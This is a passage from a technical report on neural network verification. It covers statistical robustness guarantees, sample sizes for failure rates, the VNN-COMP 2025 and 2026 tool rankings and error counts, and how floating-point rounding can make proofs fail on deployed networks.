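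Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce computation further by weakening the claim. They replace the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a calibration set of unlabelled images from the same source as the future ones. The test can falsely approve an image whose label an attacker has changed. The guarantee limits these false approvals to at most a chosen share, such as 5%, on average over future images.

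The calibration uses the same smoothing formula but applies it to the average error instead of to one image. To keep false approvals at or below 5% under attacks of radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5, one version of the method calibrates to a rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%, on unattacked noisy images. An attack within that radius can then raise the rate to at most 5%.

On ImageNet, the faster test approved 56% of images at this radius, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It needed one run of the network instead of 1,950, in addition to the 50 runs that both methods use to choose the label. If the component falls back on the full certificate whenever the faster test rejects an image, the approved share rises to 72%, but the average number of runs rises to 779.

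The 5% guarantee has three limits. First, it is an average over all classes, so every false approval could fall on one class that makes up 5% of the images, such as pedestrians at night. Second, the 5% is a share of all images, not only the approved ones. If the test approves 56% of images, up to 9% of the approved ones could be false approvals. Third, the average is also taken over the random choice of calibration set, so the rate for one particular set can exceed 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues state the first and third limits. A component that must protect every class needs a separate calibration for each one, with enough images in each.

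### Reachable sets from samples

NNV's probabilistic mode builds reachable sets in a similar way. It runs the network on random inputs from the region and fits a simpler model to the results. It then draws a separate sample, the calibration set, and measures how far the simpler model's output is from the network's on each input. It enlarges the simpler model's reachable set by one of the largest of these errors. This technique, conformal inference, needs no assumption about the network's structure.

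Tumlin and colleagues guarantee, with at least 99.9% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, that a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the reachable set. They use 9,230 calibration inputs for each property, the smallest number that gives this guarantee when the tool enlarges the reachable set by the second-largest error. With the largest error, 6,905 inputs would be enough, but a single outlier could then make the reachable set much bigger.

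They tested the mode on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in images, using three properties chosen at random from a benchmark of 72. NNV returned "holds" for all three, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. This verdict means something different from "holds" in NNV's exact mode because, as Tumlin and colleagues warn, the set may omit the outputs of some inputs.

For the network g, a set that covers 99.9% of uniformly drawn inputs may leave out all the negative outputs, which come from only 0.025% of inputs. NNV could then return "holds" for a false property without breaking its guarantee. Smoothing also relies on random samples, but its formula extends the result to every change within the radius. The conformal guarantee applies only to randomly drawn inputs, so it is poor evidence of safety against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

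### How many samples a failure rate needs

Many safety requirements take the form of a failure rate, such as "at most one wrong answer in 10,000 inputs". The formula for agreeing votes also gives the number of tests. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that q is below 1/10,000, an engineer needs

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

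Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples with no failures. At this confidence level, the number of samples needed is about 3 divided by the target rate, so a target of one in a million takes 3 million samples and one in a billion takes 3 billion. Raising the confidence to 99.9% for the 1 in 10,000 target increases the number from 30,000 to about 69,000. If one sample fails, 95% confidence in that target takes about 47,400 samples.

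The formula assumes that the samples are independent, come from the conditions of use, and have known right answers. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but these frames show one road in one kind of weather, so they are much weaker evidence than 30,000 separate encounters. The network must also stay the same. If a team finds a failure, retrains the network and repeats the test on the same samples, passing no longer supports the claim, because the team has fitted the network to the test.

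### Weighting errors by how often they matter

Proofs and tests can contribute to the same estimate. A reliability model by Zhao, Dong, Huang and colleagues divides the input space into small cells. For each cell i, it needs the probability wᵢ that an input in service falls there and the error rate λᵢ of the network within the cell. The probability of a wrong answer on the next input is then

w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + w₃λ₃ + …

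Together, the wᵢ form the operational profile. A verifier can show that λᵢ is zero by proving that the network gives one label throughout the cell, provided that label is correct for every input in it. In other cells, tests can give an upper bound on λᵢ. A cautious engineer sets λᵢ to 1 in cells that nobody has examined.

Suppose that proofs cover 90% of use, tests give an error rate of 0.001 for another 9%, and 1% remains unexamined:

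| Part of the input space | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved free of errors | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Tested | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Unexamined | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.01009 |

The bound is about 0.0101, or one wrong answer in 99 inputs. The unexamined 1% accounts for 99% of the bound, so better results in the tested part would hardly change it. Examining half of that 1%, and finding an error rate of 0.001 there too, would reduce the bound to about 0.0051.

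In the model, proofs can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If 90% of use is proven free of errors, the other 10% can fail once in 1,000 inputs while the overall failure rate stays at one in 10,000. To demonstrate that rate, a team needs about 3,000 failure-free samples from the other 10%, compared with 30,000 from all conditions if it has no proofs.

The weights are estimates too. If the unexamined part makes up 2% of use instead of 1%, the bound doubles. There are also far too many cells, or small neighbourhoods of images, to examine one by one, so engineers need to group them by a few features, such as lighting and distance, and justify applying one error rate to everything in a group. The resulting rate describes the component, and engineers can use it as an input to a model of the whole system.

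### A proposal for certifying black boxes

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose basing the approval of AI systems on failure rates. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act demand acceptable risk without giving a number for it. In their procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and describes the disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then shows by sampling that the system's failure probability stays below that limit. The test doesn't require access to the network's weights, so an outside body can repeat it.

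The sampling method, RoMA, generates random variations of one input. For each variation, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. If these values follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong class would exceed a set threshold. A second method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one class and adds a margin for sampling error.

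Because RoMA assumes a normal distribution, it can estimate the probability of failures that do not appear in its samples. Suppose the recorded values average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is then six standard deviations above the average, and the estimated probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion. But in 1,000 samples from a normal distribution, the highest value is usually little more than three standard deviations above the average. So neither the samples nor a test for normality can provide evidence about the region where the failures would occur. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the guarantee fails when the values are not normal.

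In a comparison on ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1%. This is encouraging for common failures but cannot confirm a rate of one in a billion. The case study, an automatic emergency brake, nevertheless adopts the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. It describes how a developer would test the brake's vision network but gives no measured failure rate.

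The test appears infeasible at this limit. gRoMA calculates its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/α)/(2t²) samples for a margin of t and confidence 1 − α. With a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images per second. The limit is also set in failures per hour, whereas RoMA estimates failures per image. At 30 images per second, a component processes 108,000 images an hour, so the limit per image would be even lower if every wrong answer could cause a failure.

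Levy and Perl calculate the total risk by adding the failure probabilities under glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Their sum resembles the reliability model of Zhao, Dong, Huang and colleagues but has no term for unlisted conditions. In the example with 1% unexamined, omitting that term would reduce the result from 0.01009 to 0.00009, which is more than a hundred times too low if the network fails in the unexamined conditions. A public limit that an outsider can check seems sound, but it would work better if testing could verify the limit and the sum included an explicit term for unlisted conditions.

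### When operation does not follow the sample

All these failure rates assume that future inputs resemble the sampled ones. This assumption may often fail in service, for example when a car model goes on sale in a country with more snow, a camera ages, or a new kind of vehicle appears on the road. The failure rate can then rise even though the network has not changed, and the original calculation does not reflect the increase. In the reliability example, the bound would rise to about 0.05 if the unexamined share grew from 1% to 5% during a winter.

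Levy and Perl propose handling unfamiliar inputs with a monitor that detects when conditions leave the certified range and starts a fallback, such as bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. If a monitor caught 90% of the unexamined inputs in the example, the bound would drop from 0.0101 to about 0.0011. The monitor then needs its own evidence, including how often it misses an unfamiliar input and how often it stops the vehicle unnecessarily.

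Another reply is to repeat the test. Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever the system or its conditions of use change. In a draft standard on statistical methods, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) asks for regular collection of representative data during operation, with more frequent checks where the risk is higher. It also states that estimates of a failure probability are "not sound", in contrast to formal proofs. Regular checks also need enough data. If the failure rate rises tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a monthly check of 300 inputs has a 74% chance of finding no failures.

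An engineer can also calculate the bound for several plausible profiles and use the worst result. This covers changes in how often known conditions occur, but not conditions that nobody thought of.

The objection affects some statistical claims more than others. A smoothing certificate for one image depends on noise the evaluator generates, so it remains valid wherever the image came from. A component with enough computing time could therefore certify each new image as it arrives, although the percentage it can certify still depends on the conditions of use.

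## The 2025 verification competition: what the tools solve and where they err

A verifier is a large program that may contain bugs, but its "holds" verdict, unlike a statistical certificate, comes with no stated chance of being wrong. VNN-COMP gives some evidence of how often verifiers err, because it runs many of them on the same problems and compares their answers. The organisers presented the 2025 results in July 2025 and the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026.

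### Rules and scoring

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The other seven ran their tools on 16 "regular" benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 "extended" ones with fewer votes. Every tool read the same ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and the teams had to finalise their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, each team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost, two with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processors instead.

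A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. To make all benchmarks count equally, the organisers divide each tool's total on a benchmark by the best tool's total and multiply by 100. An instance therefore counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. In 2026, one instance of a 12-instance controller benchmark was worth up to 8.3 points in the overall score, while one of the 1,080 instances in a language benchmark was worth less than 0.1.

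A score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a set of 60 hard image problems, of which it solved 38.

### The rankings of 2025 and 2026

The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table combines the regular-track results of Ladner and colleagues with the places from 2025.

| Tool | Main method | 2025 place | 2026 place | 2026 score | Solved | Wrong or unsupported |
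|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bounding and splitting | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of methods | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Reachable sets with splitting | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic search with bounds | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | Reachable sets | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | Reachable sets with splitting | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
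| Bright | Bounding and splitting | – | 7 | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | Reachable sets | – | 8 | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | Attack, then bounds without splitting | – | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | Bounding and splitting | – | 10 | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | Reachable sets | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | Search for counterexamples | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | Attack and interval bounds with splitting | – | 13 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

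Vibecheck came second in its first year. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, write it over two months, and the competition found no wrong verdicts among its answers. That is a good result for AI-written code, but people who want to rely on its proofs may still want to know whether anyone has read the program.

The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. This could have favoured its own tool but probably didn't decide the ranking, because α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the other 17 benchmarks, and the order of the top four tools stays the same if only those 17 count.

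SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that its developer entered as a baseline. It runs the standard gradient attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of the instances, including 149 of the 150 in a malware benchmark. A high success rate on a benchmark can therefore mean that the problems were easy.

### How NeuralSAT and SobolBox search

NeuralSAT represents each ReLU as a true-or-false variable, for active or inactive, and looks for a combination of values under which the network could violate the property. It sets one variable at a time and computes bounds on the network's output under the choices made so far. If the bounds rule out a violation, it records a rule against combining the responsible choices again, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning.

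In the running example, ReLU(x) is active when x ≥ 0 and ReLU(x + 0.5) is inactive when x ≤ −0.5. No input meets both conditions, so NeuralSAT can record the rule "ReLU(x) is inactive or ReLU(x + 0.5) is active". Whenever it later sets ReLU(x + 0.5) to inactive, it can use the rule to set ReLU(x) to inactive too, without computing bounds again. Even in a network with 300 ReLUs, one such rule about two of them removes a quarter of all active/inactive patterns.

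The search returns "holds" when the rules have excluded every combination. In the running example, splitting on ReLU(x + 0.5) is enough, because the linear bounds exclude a violation in both cases.

SobolBox returns "holds" without computing such bounds. It samples points from a Sobol sequence, which covers a region more evenly than random draws, and an optimiser refines the most extreme ones. The true range of outputs can still be wider than the range it finds. Suppose the narrow dip in the network g from the first section were at x = 0.3 instead of 0. The output is constant at 0.1 on both sides of the dip, so the optimiser has no slope to follow. Unless a point lands in the dip, SobolBox finds a range of 0.1 to 1.6 and wrongly returns "holds" for "g(x) is above 0".

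The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 correct "holds" verdicts in 2026, although none of them is a proof. The tool scored 100 on two benchmarks, with 79 "holds" verdicts between them. Its guesses were good, but the score doesn't show whether the tool is sound.

### What the error counts include

The last column of the table combines "holds" verdicts that another tool's counterexample refutes with "violated" verdicts that lack a valid counterexample. In a safety argument, a false "holds" is much more dangerous than a false alarm, which mostly wastes the engineer's time.

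Readers can sometimes infer from the published totals which fault occurred. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, ACT found counterexamples for 46 of the 47 violated instances and made three errors. At most one error can be on the remaining violated instance, so at least two were false alarms. Judging by the totals alone, most of the other errors could be either fault.

The errors were also concentrated in one benchmark. Excluding Agate, most of whose errors were faulty counterexamples, the tools made 180 errors, 140 of them on the language benchmark. NeuralSAT made 86 errors there while solving 963 instances correctly. So many errors on one benchmark look more like one recurring fault than 86 separate ones. Penalties for errors made NeuralSAT's total negative on this benchmark and one other, and negative totals count as zero. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 1,866 overall and finished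 ahead of PyRAT.

There could be more false "holds" verdicts than the table suggests, because a tool loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Guessing "holds" gains points on average if other tools refute fewer than one guess in 16, since a refuted guess loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains.

Two image benchmarks show how much this depends on the choice of instances. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark deliberately kept some images with known counterexamples, and tools refuted 33 of the 200 instances in 2026. A program that always answered "holds" would have lost 3,280 points. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark removed nearly every image on which a strong attack succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample, so the same program would have earned the full 2,000 points.

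ACT earned those 2,000 points by answering "holds" on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. ACT may have proved all 200, and its developers have built in a check that compares sampled runs of the network with the computed bounds to catch mistakes of this kind. But ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, so the transformer result is surprising, and the competition cannot confirm it. Ladner and colleagues repeat the designers' warning that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools. An engineer should wait for a second tool or a checkable proof to confirm the result before relying on it.

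### Why a looser rule finds more mistakes

In 2025 the organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded arithmetic differently. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

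Allowing a tolerance when checking counterexamples makes more "holds" verdicts look wrong. Suppose the property is "f(x) is above 0.09995" and the lowest value of f is 0.1, at x = 0.5. The property holds, since a counterexample would need an output of at most 0.09995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would accept any output up to 0.10005, so x = 0.5 would pass as a counterexample, and every tool that had correctly returned "holds" would be recorded as wrong.

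Exact checking, by contrast, can miss false proofs. If a true counterexample violates the limit by a tiny amount, rounding in the organisers' reference run can move the output back to the permitted side, so a false "holds" is not penalised. The looser rule catches some of these false proofs but also counts some true ones as false, so neither rule's count can be taken as the number of unsound proofs.

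Under the 2026 rules, only an exact counterexample can overturn a "holds" result. As a compromise, a counterexample still earns full points if its input lies exactly inside the region but its output misses the limit by up to 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues say that this tolerance avoids punishing small numerical differences without changing the problem.

It also means that two contradictory answers can both earn points, and this seems to have happened. On a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 "holds" verdicts and Vibecheck for 17 "violated" verdicts. These add up to 51, so at least one instance must have received both verdicts, with no penalty for either tool. A property that can receive both verdicts is too close to the limit to be useful in a safety argument. The engineer should ask for a proof with a margin larger than the possible rounding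 error.

### Benchmarks with planted or known answers

Comparing tools with each other cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Some benchmarks therefore contain answers that their designers know in advance.

In 2025 every instance of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so any "holds" verdict probably pointed to a bug. The drawback is that a team could simply have told its tool never to return "holds" on this benchmark. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties and adds a second network. Five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances, but they differed greatly on the rest:

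| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

CORA found no counterexamples, but it returned no false "holds". For someone who needs trustworthy proofs, this is better behaviour than NeuralSAT's, although NeuralSAT solved more instances. α,β-CROWN lost first place on a benchmark its own team had designed because of its single error.

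SAT ReLU translates random 3-SAT problems into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. Half of the 100 problems have a solution and half do not, and the designer knows which. Finding the solutions was fairly easy, as even SobolBox found 49 of 50. Proving that no solution exists was harder. Five tools did so for all 50 unsolvable problems, while NNV and n2v did so for none.

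Another approach is to use pairs of problems that must have the same answer. ReluSplitter turns a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It replaces ReLUs that are always active or always inactive with ones that can be either. For example, if z lies between 0.5 and 1.5, then ReLU(z) is always active and equals z. The expression ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1 also equals z, but each of its ReLUs can be active or inactive. If a tool returned "holds" for one network and "violated" for the other, one of the verdicts would be wrong, unless rounding made the networks behave differently.

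Manino and colleagues have built a similar collection, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, for general software verifiers, which analyze the network as program code. It contains 912 pieces of code with known verdicts, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks.

These tests mostly use small networks with common operations, so they can miss a bug in a rarer type of layer. The 2026 competition did not treat the known answers as definitive, but its organisers plan to explore doing so in future editions.

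### How large the verified networks are

The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty, which also depends heavily on how many inputs can change. The table gives both numbers for some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs in 1,000 classes | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
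| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. These properties range from allowing a single pixel to change to allowing every pixel to change. If only one pixel can change, the verifier has to handle at most three varying colour values. The claim that a tool has verified a network of this size is therefore true but can easily mislead unless it also states how many pixels could change and by how much.

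Only five numbers control each image of a vehicle that the generator networks produce, although these networks also look large. One number sets the distance and the other four set the surroundings. The property requires a second network to estimate a distance close to the requested one. A proof covers the images that the generator can produce from those five numbers, but real camera images may differ.

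The tools still cannot verify some smaller networks. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to −1 and 1, which suits computers with little memory. The most accurate classifier recognises 96% of German test signs. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, so good test accuracy did not indicate robustness here.

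### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are hard to verify because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input and use more kinds of nonlinear functions than ReLU networks do. Even a simple product loosens interval bounds. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x · x between −1 and 1, although x · x is never negative.

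The two transformers in the competition are small and simplified. They have two or three layers, each with three attention heads, which relate different patches of an image to each other. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times as large as the bigger of the two transformers.

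The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids this problem by verifying only a small classifier. One of its two classifiers detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical queries. The benchmark's designers prepared each property in four steps:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognise.
2. Generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters, words or the whole sentence.
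3. Use a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
4. Draw the smallest box around all these lists.

The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both decided all 1,080 instances and found that 418 hold and 662 are violated.

The proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A new paraphrase can fall outside the box, so a "holds" verdict doesn't cover every way of asking the question. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could write. The designers suggest using such a classifier as a filter in front of a larger system. A proof for the filter would support a narrow claim about which inputs it recognises, but would not cover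 the answers of the model behind it.

Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which NeuralSAT's developers aim to verify large GPT models, the family that includes ChatGPT's models. Size is only one of the obstacles. Verifying that a model gives no harmful medical advice would first require stating this as a precise condition on the model's outputs, and there is no agreed way to do that.

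### Using the results in an assurance case

The errors are a good reason to check important properties with more than one tool. The tools should differ in both method and code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN compute their bounds with the same library, so a bug in it could affect both. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN would be a better pair.

The record should also include undecided cases. α,β-CROWN left about 6% of the regular instances undecided in 2026, but the share varied widely by benchmark, from none on many to 77 of 200 for the vision transformers. The share for a new network could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

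A competition score also doesn't show how reliable a tool will be on a new network. Vibecheck has 1,947 credited "holds" verdicts in the regular track, and no other tool refuted any of its verdicts. The formula for failure-free tests would put its rate of false "holds" below about one in 650 with 95% confidence, but only if the instances were a random sample and every error had been found. The instances come from a few families of networks, so they aren't a random sample, and false verdicts can go unnoticed. Most teams also tune their tools to the benchmarks, and someone with a new network starts without that tuning.

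A test on the network itself is more informative. An engineer can run the network on some inputs from the region, note the lowest output, and ask the tool to prove that every output in the region is clearly higher. This property is false, because the input that gave the lowest output is a counterexample. If the tool returns "holds", the engineer cannot trust its other proofs for this network. A result of "violated" or "unknown" is not evidence that the tool is sound, but the test takes little effort and can expose a fault in how the tool reads the file or handles a particular layer.

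## Deployed networks whose arithmetic differs from the proof

In 2025, some of the competition's counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another because of rounding, a problem Kaulen and colleagues had not seen in earlier years. Replaying a counterexample exposes the difference, but a "holds" verdict has no input to replay, so a proof can be wrong about the machine that runs the network without anyone noticing.

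### Rounding and the order of a sum

A computer stores a floating-point number as a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of two. The whole number has 24 binary digits in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, and 53 in double precision, the 64-bit format. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. The processor therefore rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, and the sum

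2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

gives 0 in single precision when computed from left to right. In double precision it gives 1. The order matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision.

A neuron adds up many products, so its output can also depend on the order in which it adds them. Manino and colleagues point out that the ONNX format does not prescribe this order. It depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once, and it can change from one run to the next on parallel hardware. Some chips also use shorter number formats, such as the 16-bit BFloat16, in which 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

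The effect is usually tiny, but it can make a property false when it holds only narrowly. In exact arithmetic, the running example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.6 equals 0.1 for every x from 0 to 1, so the property "f(x) is at least 0.1" is true. At x = 0.5 + 3/2²⁴, which is about 0.50000018, single precision cannot represent x + 0.5 exactly and rounds it up, and the output becomes about 0.09999996. If the program adds 0.6 before it subtracts the third term, the output is about 0.09999990. Both outputs are below 0.1, so the deployed network violates the property.

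### Three sources of false assurance

A "holds" verdict can mislead an engineer for three quite different reasons:

- Rounding in the verifier. Verifiers use floating-point arithmetic too. If the true lower bound on an output is −0.00000001 and the verifier rounds it to 0, it will "prove" that the output is never negative. Careful tools prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.
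- A bug in the verifier. A programmer may have forgotten a case or misread a file format. ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, contained a faulty algorithm that its developers discovered only when they had a benchmark with known answers. Before the fix, it gave 295 wrong verdicts on 912 programs.
- The implementation gap. The verifier correctly proves a property of the network in real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network computes something slightly different.

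### Soundness for the deployed network

Szász and colleagues define the implementation gap by stating the verification problem twice. Let D be the region of inputs, and let f be the network with the margins between classes as its outputs. The usual problem is to prove that

for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0.

The problem for the deployed network is to prove that

for every x in D that the platform can represent, and every z in r(x), z ≥ 0.

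Here r(x) is the set of outputs that the deployed network can give for x. It can have several members because the order of operations may vary between runs. Neither statement implies the other. In the running example, the first kind of statement is true and the second is false. The reverse can happen when an exact output just below 0 rounds to 0.

A verifier that rounds its bounds outwards is sound for f, the network in exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues prove that it need not be sound for the deployed network. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because its proof would still be about f.

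The sum from the beginning of the section shows why. A verifier that computes intervals in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 never has to round, so it concludes that the result is exactly 1. This is mathematically correct, but a platform that adds the 1 earlier outputs 0. If the verifier follows that platform's order instead, it encloses 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 and ends with the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the result of every order.

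Szász and colleagues show that, in general, a verifier's lower bound is valid for all orders if it follows the order with the lowest floating-point result, and its upper bound is valid for all orders if it follows the one with the highest. Other orders don't guarantee valid bounds. Finding the right order is hard, since there are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time. Sorting from largest to smallest does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Linear bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness, because both reduce to interval calculations when the verifier adds up known constants.

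Researchers have also built networks that exploit the difference between the deployed arithmetic and the arithmetic in the proof, and none of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested caught all of them. An engineer who trained the network and knows its history can reasonably treat this difference as a small numerical error that matters mainly near a limit. That assumption is much less safe for a network from an unknown supplier.

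### Verifying the program code

One remedy is to verify the program that the device runs. Verifiers for C code follow each rounding step, and the code specifies the order of every sum. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on the 912 programs of NeuroCodeBench 2.0. They created the whole-network programs with converters that turn a network file into plain C for small devices. For single functions, they found the correct verdicts by trying all 2³² possible 32-bit inputs, about 4.3 billion.

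The conversion to C gave some evidence of the gap. Of 208 violated properties taken from VNN-COMP, two had counterexamples that no longer worked in the C version, and the researchers removed those two from the collection.

Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

| Tool | Correct | False "holds" | False "violated" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
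| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC decided the most programs, but a quarter of its verdicts were false alarms. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC did best. The researchers who ran the comparison help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified. ESBMC has not improved steadily since the 2024 version shown in the table. The 2025 version got 231 programs right and 10 wrong, and the 2026 version got 114 right and none wrong.

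Network size is the main obstacle. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict for 42% of the programs with a single layer but only 3% of those with a control network. All of that 3% comes from CBMC, which gave the correct verdict for 80 of the 296 control-network programs. No tool decided any of the 35 programs in another group, taken from VNN-COMP. The networks in these two groups have between 64 and 512 neurons, about the size of an ACAS Xu network.

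Functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent are another source of differences, because their exact rounding depends on the mathematics library. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of one library, CBMC's wrong verdicts on the 180 affected programs almost disappeared, but the number of programs it decided fell from 169 to 57. A proof about code that calls these functions therefore needs to specify the library and its version.

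Code-level verification rightly checks the code itself, and it is already useful for an activation function or a small layer, but it isn't yet practical for a whole network. The proof also applies only if the device runs the verified C code and the compiler preserves the order of the additions. It doesn't cover a graphics processor that uses its own library, because that processor runs a different program.

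### Fixed-point networks

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of one fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding these numbers is exact, so the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Only multiplication needs rounding, and each rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to proofs that hold in practice.

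With a step of 1/256, the 0.6 in the running example becomes 154/256. For every x from 0 to 1 that is a multiple of the step, the output is then

154/256 − 128/256 = 26/256 ≈ 0.1016,

in whatever order the device adds the terms.

Rounding the weights to fixed point changes the function the network computes, so the team has to verify the fixed-point network itself, prove that no sum overflows, and measure its accuracy again. A coarser rounding step saves memory but changes the function more.

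A network with 8-bit weights, often called a quantised network, may use floating-point rather than fixed-point arithmetic. Some chips have 8-bit floating-point formats, and some programs store weights in 8 bits but add in floating point. The star-set proofs for a digit classifier with slightly varying weights cover errors in one layer's weights as large as those from 8-bit rounding, but they don't cover rounding in the sums.

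### A margin on the output

An engineer can instead prove a stronger property than the component needs and use the difference to absorb rounding. This requires a limit on the rounding error. For a sum of n floating-point numbers in any order, a standard limit is

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in single precision. Applied to the running example, and with the rounding of 0.6 and x + 0.5 added, it gives a total error below 0.000001. The original property, "f(x) is above 0", holds with a margin of 0.1, so it is safe on any single-precision platform.

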